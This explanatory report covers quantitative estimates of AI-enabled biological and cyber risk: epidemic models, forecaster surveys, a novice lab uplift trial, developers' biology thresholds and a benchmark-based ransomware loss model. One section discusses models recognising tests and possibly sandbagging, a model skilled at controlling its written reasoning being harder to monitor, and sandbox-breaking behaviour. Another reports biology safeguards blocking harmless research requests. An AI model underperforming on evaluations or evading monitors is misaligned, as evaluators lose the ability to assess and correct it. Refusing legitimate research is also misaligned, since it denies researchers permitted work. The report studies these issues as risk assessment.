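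In his tests, the factors reinforce one another. The median stays below 10,000 deaths a year when he raises only laboratory success among STEM graduates, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raises only their willingness, to one per million. When he raises both, it exceeds 100,000. He finds that the baseline's wide ranges come mainly from uncertainty about how many PhDs would attempt an attack and how bad the worst epidemics could be. In a further scenario, AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses, and the estimate reaches 52,000 deaths a year (4,000 to 985,000), mostly because he raises the assumed death toll of an epidemic to 10 million.

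Past attacks are too few to narrow these ranges much. If two relevant cases occurred in 30 years, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 30 years. Unreported plots add more uncertainty. Public records suggest one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic with an engineered virus, and another 30 years without such an attack would barely help distinguish a yearly risk of 0.15% from one of 1%. The chance of no attack in that time is 96% at the lower risk and 74% at the higher.

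Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates for the scenario were a yearly probability of 0.6% and 8,000 deaths. These estimates offer only limited support for the model, because the reviewers had read the draft first and some of their individual ranges did not overlap.

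### From a limit on deaths to a threshold

The calculation can also start with a tolerable level of harm and find the uplift that should trigger safeguards, as in the invented fraud case. With the table's values, each percentage point added to STEM graduates' laboratory success rate means 780 more expected deaths a year, if their willingness stays the same. The thresholds below leave the other two groups unchanged.

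| Added deaths tolerated per year | Threshold if willingness stays the same | Threshold if willingness doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 5,000 | 6.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 10,000 | 12.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 20,000 | 25.6 points | 12.3 points |

Someone who tolerates 10,000 extra deaths and expects willingness to double would set a stricter threshold than someone who tolerates only 5,000 but expects no change.

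A strict limit is also hard to test. A trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2.3%, but only about 85 in each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 11%. A ten-point threshold is therefore close to the smallest that a trial of realistic size can test, whether or not the risk it allows is acceptable.

Righetti concludes that his scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. But the definition describes how bad an outcome is, while his figure is an average over many years without an epidemic and a rare year with millions of deaths. An epidemic that killed millions would meet the definition even at the baseline probability, so the comparison doesn't show how large an increase in probability would be intolerable.

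### What 68 forecasters expected

Bridget Williams and colleagues instead asked people to estimate the overall risk directly. Their 2025 study, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities arriving in early 2026.

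The median expert initially put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because enabling half of all non-experts to make the virus is much more directly dangerous than scoring well on a written test. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have taken the test score as a sign of many other abilities.

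Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but by April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already did. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. However, a test that AI passes years earlier than expected may be a weaker sign of danger than people assumed when forecasting.

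Safeguards removed most of the added risk in their estimates. If half of non-experts could make the virus, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. An AI developer controls only the protections on its own model, so whether a capability is tolerable may depend partly on laws governing synthetic DNA companies.

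The fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is similar to Righetti's sevenfold rise, but the two studies aren't independent. He used this survey for several of his inputs, and the institute recommended his five superforecasters from among the survey's participants.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticised research in this area as new, often speculative and limited in its methods. The most important unknown was how much AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues measured this in the largest trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

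Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together modelled the skills needed to make a virus. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

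Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. It is also compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7, so the trial is evidence against a ten-point uplift for these tasks and AI models.

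Participants with AI did better on the less decisive measures. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial had little power to detect a moderate effect because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also differs from the one in Righetti's threshold. Participants did separate, partly simplified tasks with materials on hand and did not have to complete the whole process, so their 6.6% cannot simply replace his 1%.

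The trial changed forecasters' opinions about risk only slightly. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it, and virologists were the least accurate. After the forecasters learned the result, their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

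The same forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. They put the outbreak risk at 0.7%, compared with 0.3% before. An uplift of 20 points added 0.4 percentage points of yearly risk, whereas Righetti's 10 points added 0.9. Part of the gap arises because the forecasters counted only outbreaks with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. His assumptions about PhDs, willingness and people without science degrees probably explain much of the rest.

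### Later AI models

Participants began with the models available in June 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived six weeks into the eight-week trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so an upper limit on the help the 2025 models gave doesn't apply to current ones. Users could also get more help from the same model as they learn to use AI better or gain tools built around it. In the trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for it to examine.

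AI appears to help novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. The effect may have been larger than in the laboratory because these tasks required no physical skill. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes a small trial in which novices only wrote plans, and laboratory trials that are still at an early stage.

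Righetti, who was also a senior author on the laboratory trial, proposed in a post for METR (2026) that researchers run a large trial at least every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Between trials, developers would rely on quicker tests, and they would tighten their safeguards if the next trial found a larger effect. Tightening safeguards later works only for models the developer can still control after release, which excludes any whose weights have been available for public download.

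## Biological thresholds applied because tests could not rule them out

Developers have to decide whether a model has reached a biological threshold before anyone can measure how much it helps a novice in the lab. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have usually applied the corresponding safeguards without proof that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic was the first to apply a biological threshold because tests could not rule it out, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) included written virology tasks, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and trials in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had taken a fivefold gain as the sign of serious risk, but the internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold gain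 would have required a score of 125%. The company concluded that it could not rule out a level of help that required its third tier of safeguards, ASL-3, and released the model with those safeguards in place.

OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as High for biology in August 2025 as a precaution, though it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met that threshold. It did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold, according to Anterola and colleagues.

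These verdicts do not show which models are more dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro may have been less capable in biology, or Google DeepMind may have used different tests or wanted more evidence before declaring a threshold reached. Google DeepMind's biological and cyber thresholds both depend on expected harm, which is much harder to demonstrate than a model's ability to help a novice. A developer that waits until it can demonstrate expected harm will usually conclude that its model is below the threshold.

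### How a rule-out works

A rule-out is a finding that the evidence is strong enough to say a model has not reached a threshold. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model raises novices' success rate by 10 percentage points or more. Three invented trial results show the possible outcomes:

| Estimated gain | 95% range | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 11 to 19 | Threshold reached |
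| 5 points | 1 to 9 | Threshold ruled out |
| 5 points | −5 to 15 | Undetermined |

The two trials with an estimate of 5 points differ only in precision. A developer that adds safeguards only when a trial proves danger would treat them alike, but one that requires a trial to rule out danger would add safeguards after the imprecise one. The second approach puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model doesn't need safeguards.

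The usual justification is that the two possible mistakes have unequal costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is past the threshold, *L* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

*p* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 20 times *C*, the developer should add safeguards whenever *p* exceeds 5%, even if the model is probably below the threshold.

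Where the burden of proof lies also affects what a developer gains from testing. If safeguards apply only once danger is proven, a company can avoid them by running a trial too small to prove anything. Requiring the company to rule out danger instead gives it a reason to pay for a larger trial.

Ruling out a threshold gets harder as models improve, because it depends on models failing tests. Once a model passes the available tests, its developer no longer has evidence that the model lacks the capability, even though passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). That month, Anthropic warned in its assessment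 of Claude Opus 4.6 that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible.

Krueger's remark is too strong for narrow claims. For example, the 153-person laboratory trial provided evidence against a ten-point uplift from the models it used. But nobody can test every user, task and way of prompting a model, so tests cannot establish the broader claim that a model is safe.

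### What the biological thresholds say

Anthropic calls its two levels CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's single level also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, so it uses the abbreviation CBRN.

| Developer | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | CB-2, before version 3.3 of the policy: it can significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. From version 3.3: it can replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon |
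| OpenAI | High: it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the technical work without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm at severe scale | None |

At the lower level, all three describe roughly the same situation, in which someone without advanced training gets enough help to make a known kind of weapon. Google DeepMind's wording fits least well because it describes people's resources, not their expertise. Anterola and colleagues infer that "low to medium resourced" means people of similar expertise, but how much money people have doesn't determine how much biology they know.

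The upper levels have less in common. Google DeepMind has no equivalent level. OpenAI has not published a test result that would count as reaching Critical, although it presented its tests of GPT-5.5 as ruling that level out.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it criticised the wording of its own thresholds. It wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed even the lower one. It also said that, on a very literal reading of the upper threshold, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic said this reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address, and that it would probably revise the text.

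Version 3.3 of the policy, which Anthropic had adopted by the end of May, changed CB-2 as shown in the table. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company described the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. The new text may well be closer to what Anthropic had always meant. But on a literal reading of the old text, many models had crossed the threshold, while Anthropic says that none has crossed the new one. A finding of "below CB-2" in April therefore means something different from the same finding in the autumn. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, for example, it wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. That is close to the old definition of CB-2, yet Anthropic placed the model below the threshold.

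### A virology test and an uplift trial

The best-known test in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio created with the Center for AI Safety. It has 322 questions on troubleshooting experiments. Expert virologists average about 22%, even in their own specialities. GPT-4o scored about 30% in 2024, Opus 4 about 35%, GPT-5 about 41% and GPT-5.5 about 52%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists the test among its evaluations for CB-1.

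If the 322 questions are treated as a random sample, a score of 42% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Small differences between models with similar scores may be due to chance, but the 30-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the experts is not. That gap is good evidence that models can give expert advice in writing, but it does not show whether a novice could carry out the advice.

Refusals also distort scores. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family on its combined index of biological tests, because developers have added safeguards that make the models refuse risky questions. A model with a lower score can therefore be safer to release without being less capable.

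Anthropic's uplift trials assess the risk more directly, because they measure what people achieve with the model. Participants wrote laboratory protocols with or without a model's help. Those with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the comparison group, and those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio of 2 would be a warning sign, so Opus 4.5 was just below that level.

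The difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little here because Anthropic tested small groups. Anterola and colleagues note that it also published the ratios without confidence intervals. In an invented trial with ten people in each group, the average score is 30% without the model and 59% with it, a ratio of 1.97. If individual scores typically vary by 15 points around each average, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 2.8, so the true effect could easily be the same as for Opus 4. The trial would need more than 4,000 people in each group to show that a true ratio of 1.97 was below 2.

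The ratio also depends on the task. The ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53 in the trial on acquiring a weapon and 1.82 in the trial on protocols, so what "twice as good" means depends on the exercise and marking scheme. Anthropic is the only developer to run these trials, and nobody outside the company can repeat them.

### When a model recognises the test

After Opus 4.5, the apparent trend reversed. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor and found it made more critical errors. This could be chance. Anterola and colleagues suggest the model may instead have recognised the trial and underperformed.

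AI models increasingly say during tests that they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

A high score is usually good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, because it cannot fake a correct solution to a hard problem, provided the answers were not in its training data. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it can also result from refusal, poor prompting or deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can remove most refusals by using a version of the model without safety training, but that version may still recognise a test and underperform.

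Developers can also look for sandbagging directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring found none. However, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which is one of the main things monitors read. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, so the fact that monitoring found no sandbagging is less reassuring.

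### The verdicts of autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was treating all its new models as past CB-1. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) said it was hard to be fully confident whether any model passed that threshold. It treated Mythos 5.1 as past the threshold because the model was broadly more capable than earlier ones it had "conservatively" treated that way. Anthropic reasoned in much the same way about Opus 5.5 later in September. Each precautionary decision thus becomes a reason for the next, going back to Opus 4, whose real position nobody established.

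Anthropic judges that none of these models has reached CB-2. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found its new ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor. Opus 5.5 sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that neither model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, though it held the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

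Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November, by giving participants 16 hours to work on stand-in projects, one of them involving viruses that infect only bacteria. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In the virus project, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

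Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had not said what result would have put the model above it. The numbers rise with each model, and he doubted that this method would identify a decisive advance ahead of time.

Anthropic has also placed the burden of proof differently at the two levels. It applied the lower threshold to Opus 4 because it was uncertain whether the model had reached it. With Mythos 5.1, it admitted uncertainty about the upper threshold but did not apply it, arguing that the model lacked the relevant capability and citing weaknesses that experts had found. On the public version of Mythos 5.1 and on Opus 5.5, it still restricted access to some biology research that could be used for harm, without saying that either model had reached CB-2. An outsider who looks only at the classification would miss this precaution.

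### Why the wordings did not lead to a common threshold

The three developers' lower thresholds are similar enough that Anterola and colleagues consider agreement on a common one feasible in principle. They could not set it because no available indicator is at once unsaturated, validated across developers and informative about the whole path to harm. Their assessment of the main candidates was as follows:

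| Indicator | Still separates models? | Validated? | Part of the path covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | Troubleshooting |
| Long written questions on biological threats | No | Yes | Planning |
| OpenAI's troubleshooting benchmark | Yes | By OpenAI only | Practical knowledge |
| Anthropic's expert uplift trials | Not a benchmark | By Anthropic only | Nearly all of it |

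Covering the whole path matters because some stages mainly require information, while others require materials, equipment or practical skill. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the information right and a 2% chance of completing the physical work, for an overall chance of 1%. Perfect information would raise the overall chance to only 2%. Raising the chance of completing the physical work to 20% instead would raise it to 10%. Existing tests mostly measure the information side, where models already do very well and can add little further risk.

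Anterola and colleagues warn against being too reassured by this. There may be several routes through a physical stage, in which case an estimate based on one route is too low. Laboratory automation and AI design tools are also starting to turn physical problems into ones that a model can help with.

Better estimates would have to come mostly from experts, because there have been so few attacks. In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, compared attack plans written with and without a language model and found no significant difference in viability. But the exercise graded whole plans, so it did not show which stages a model made easier.

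Anterola and colleagues specify how a future threshold would work. Experts would estimate a model's effect on each stage, and simulations would combine the estimates. The threshold would apply if the increase in the overall chance of success exceeded a set ratio, for example 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulations. A model would stay below the threshold only if at least 90% of the simulations gave a smaller increase, which in effect requires ruling out a larger one. But they also want statistically significant uplift in the physical stages, which requires proof of danger. The two conditions would often conflict when there are only a few experts and they disagree widely.

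The specification also concerns attacks with mass casualties, far more than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California law's definition of catastrophic risk. So a model could create a catastrophic risk under the law without reaching the common threshold.

SecureBio doubts that there will be a single clear threshold for dangerous biological ability, because causing harm requires physical work and models can help with that work to varying degrees. It recommends running standard tests the same way on every model so that scores can be compared, but someone would still have to decide how much help is too much.

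### Whether precaution empties the threshold of meaning

If a developer treats a model as past a threshold whenever tests cannot rule that out, the label is weak evidence of what the model can do. Anthropic treats both Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, as past CB-1, although Haiku 5.5 scored below even the older Opus 5 on the relevant tests. People may also get used to crossed thresholds. Models with this label have been on general release since May 2025, and the lack of a disaster does not show whether the safeguards worked or were never needed.

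Precautionary safeguards also block legitimate research, so *C* in the inequality above is not small for a virologist. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they caught too many harmless requests, but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security, but still refuses most biology research tasks. Organisations doing such research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

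Defenders of the practice can reply that a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards in time, which does not require measuring ability precisely. If Anthropic had waited for the 153-person trial, Opus 4 would have been available for months without ASL-3 protection, and the result still would not have ruled out a smaller uplift. Developers can also vary safeguards within a class. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 narrower biology restrictions than Opus 5.5, so the restrictions partly reflect differences between the models that their shared label hides.

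This is a good reason to act early but a weaker reason to leave the question open. Sixteen months after the decision on Opus 4, Anthropic still could not say with confidence whether any model had passed CB-1. Once safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to find out. A developer could maintain its incentive by publishing its finding (reached, ruled out or undetermined) separately from its choice of safeguards, and by stating what result would change the finding.

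## Cyber risk models built from benchmark scores

Estimates of biological risk have few past attacks to draw on. Cybercrime happens every day, and police forces, security companies and victims record at least some of it, so a risk model for cyberattacks can start from a baseline that relies more on data. It is harder to estimate how that baseline changes when criminals use an AI model that scores, say, 60% on a hacking test.

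SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a procedure for turning benchmark scores into risk estimates in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. The aim is to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level, we can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. A government or developer could compare that estimate directly with a risk threshold.

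### Six steps from benchmark to loss

The method runs as follows:

1. Choose the scenarios. SaferAI's categories of attacker, target and attack combine in 560 ways. The researchers kept nine combinations that were realistic, mostly common already, and likely to change with AI.
2. Build a model of each scenario from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss from each success.
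3. Estimate the baseline value of each factor, with no real help from AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that stand in for how useful an AI would be to an attacker.
5. Estimate the uplift. Experts judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the yearly loss.

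An indicator must meet three criteria. It must be unsaturated, so that it still separates stronger AI models from weaker ones. The research community must have validated it, which SaferAI judges by signs such as citations and use on well-known leaderboards. Its tasks must be relevant to the part of the attack it informs. SaferAI prefers benchmarks to uplift trials because benchmarks are cheap and anyone can run the same benchmark on each new model. Benchmarks also let experts reason about abilities that no AI has yet.

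The researchers looked at two dozen cyber benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 tasks from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. It measures a task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them.

SaferAI could not always meet the relevance criterion. Several scenarios depend on manipulating people, which neither benchmark tests. For ransom negotiations, the researchers used Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks and victims may be more willing to pay when the encryption is strong. They concede that the size of a ransom may have little to do with performance on either benchmark.

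### A ransomware baseline of about $100 million

The worked example is about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In it, groups of about ten people with around $1 million to spend rent the ransomware from a larger criminal business and attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They also steal data and threaten to publish it.

Murray and colleagues counted the groups by starting from an estimated 700 affiliates, the people and groups who rent ransomware. They assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both lock and steal data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about 10 groups, with a range from 1 to 40. Some of the percentages are very uncertain. For example, their sources' estimates of the share of ransomware cases involving data theft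 range from 30% to 96%.

They had three estimates of how many attempts each group makes in a year: 150 from the hours the work takes, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay together. They chose 200. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model uses 6.4%. At that rate, they would rise to roughly 550 and 625 attempts.

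The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of getting through nine steps, which range from 50% to 90%. Each success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, on average $550,000, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. With the total loss rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

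A rough check supports this figure. If the roughly 3,000 affiliates each brought in as much as a member of these groups, ransom payments worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The researchers cite a total of $813 million for 2024. With 550 attempts per group, the same calculation would give about $1.65 billion.

### What the experts had to estimate

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered ten quantities in the model, such as the number of groups and the chance of getting into the network. For each, they imagined five AI models of increasing ability, each of which could reliably solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty but usually failed on harder ones. A typical question was how many groups would carry out such attacks if a given task was the hardest the AI could reliably do.

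Each expert therefore made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Between the rounds, the experts discussed their reasoning in an online workshop. They did not estimate uplift for steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, because AI could add little there.

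Much of the discussion was about what holds ransomware groups back. Some experts thought it was slow technical work, which AI could speed up greatly. Others replied that newcomers need a reputation and the trust of an established criminal business, and that more attacks attract more attention from the police. Some argued that ransom payments depend on what the victim can afford, however good the attacker's AI is.

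The answers varied in quality. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Experts did not consistently give wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation between the two was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another.

The experts' estimates are for hypothetical AI models that can do every task up to a certain difficulty and nothing harder. Real models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty, so someone has to decide which hypothetical model a real one resembles. The best system with published BountyBench results, which ran on OpenAI's o3, had found five flaws, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. SaferAI added up these ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task (1 + 2 + 3 and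 so on) until the next rank would take the total past 113, which meant stopping at 14. The system therefore counts as one that can do only the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved just two of those and three much harder ones.

### From ranges to a simulated loss

Each expert's range becomes a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely the expert considers each value. For probabilities, SaferAI uses beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as the number of groups, it uses a related curve called a PERT distribution, whose average is

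(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If an expert thinks 12 groups most likely but considers anything from 4 to 58 possible, the average is about 18. It is well above the best guess because the range stretches much further up than down. (SaferAI adjusts the ends of the curve to match how confident the expert is in the range.)

SaferAI then combines the curves in a Monte Carlo simulation, the method Righetti used for his epidemic estimates. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. The ransomware figures come from 100,000 runs. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from one year to the next.

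Using one expert per run keeps each expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups to make 200 attempts each, and another expects 30 groups to make 600 each. Each run then produces a total of either 2,000 or 18,000 attempts, and the average is 10,000. If the simulation chose the number of groups and the number of attempts independently, some runs would combine the two experts' answers and produce totals of 6,000. This would lower the average to 8,000 and make the extremes look less likely.

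### Several answers for the same scenario

The nine human experts did not have time to repeat this work for every scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, each a different kind of specialist. A human expert checked their estimates for implausible values. The simulated experts also worked on the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared with the human experts' answers.

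The table uses the simulated experts' most likely value for each factor. Multiplying these values gives a rough comparison with the baseline.

| | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Loss per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
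| Yearly loss | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

The four changes are each modest, but multiplied together they increase the yearly loss almost sixfold. Even with the stronger AI, the chance of success only slightly more than doubles, and the loss per success rises by about a sixth.

The full simulation gives lower central figures. For the AI of late 2025, the most likely yearly loss is $103 million, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. For an AI that saturates both benchmarks, it is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million figure can't be compared with the $102 million baseline to show that the AI of 2025 made no difference, because the two were calculated differently. The $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the baseline is a product of best guesses, which Murray and colleagues themselves consider an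 unsound way to combine skewed estimates.

Neither figure is an average. A lognormal distribution, a common choice for lopsided quantities, would have an average of about $450 million if it had the same 90% range as the simulation for late 2025. As with Righetti's estimates, the verdict can depend on the statistic. If a regulator allowed expected losses of $300 million a year in this scenario, the results would be:

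| Central figure used | AI of late 2025 | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value in the simulation | $103 million: within the limit | $196 million: within the limit |
| Product of the most likely values | $258 million: within the limit | $590 million: over |
| Average of a matching lognormal distribution | About $450 million: over | About $780 million: over |

The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies the number of groups, the attempts and the losses. If the simulated experts' figures for all three were half the human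 experts' figures, their total would be an eighth as large.

The difference is partly due to the human experts' very high upper values, which raised the average loss above the middle half of the simulated results. Their estimates for the AI of 2025 also referred to an easier Cybench task, which took the fastest human team 11 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for the task used with the simulated experts. No record of real losses exists to show which group was closer. The choice between them still matters because Anterola and colleagues use SaferAI's estimates for their proposed common cyber threshold.

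### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

In the nine scenarios, the attackers range from amateurs, who redirect invoice payments, to a state's best hackers, who steal weapons designs. The AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven scenarios, most of all in the amateurs' scenario, which relies on phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over money or access). Expected losses were even higher with an AI that saturates the benchmarks.

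The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, where the estimates fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But some of the decrease came from the way they expressed uncertainty. For example, if the baseline ransom payment is most likely $100,000 but could be anywhere from $50,000 to $600,000, the PERT formula gives an average of $175,000. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to $110,000 but gives a range of only $80,000 to $150,000, the average falls to about $112,000. The estimated harm falls even though the expert expects AI to help attackers. The count of seven out of nine is therefore weaker evidence about where AI helps.

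None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. These results therefore don't support a developer's choice to consider only beginners, or only experts, in its cyber threshold.

### What happens when Cybench saturates

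SaferAI chose Cybench partly because it was unsaturated. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about half by late 2025. AI models have since saturated it, so it no longer meets SaferAI's first criterion.

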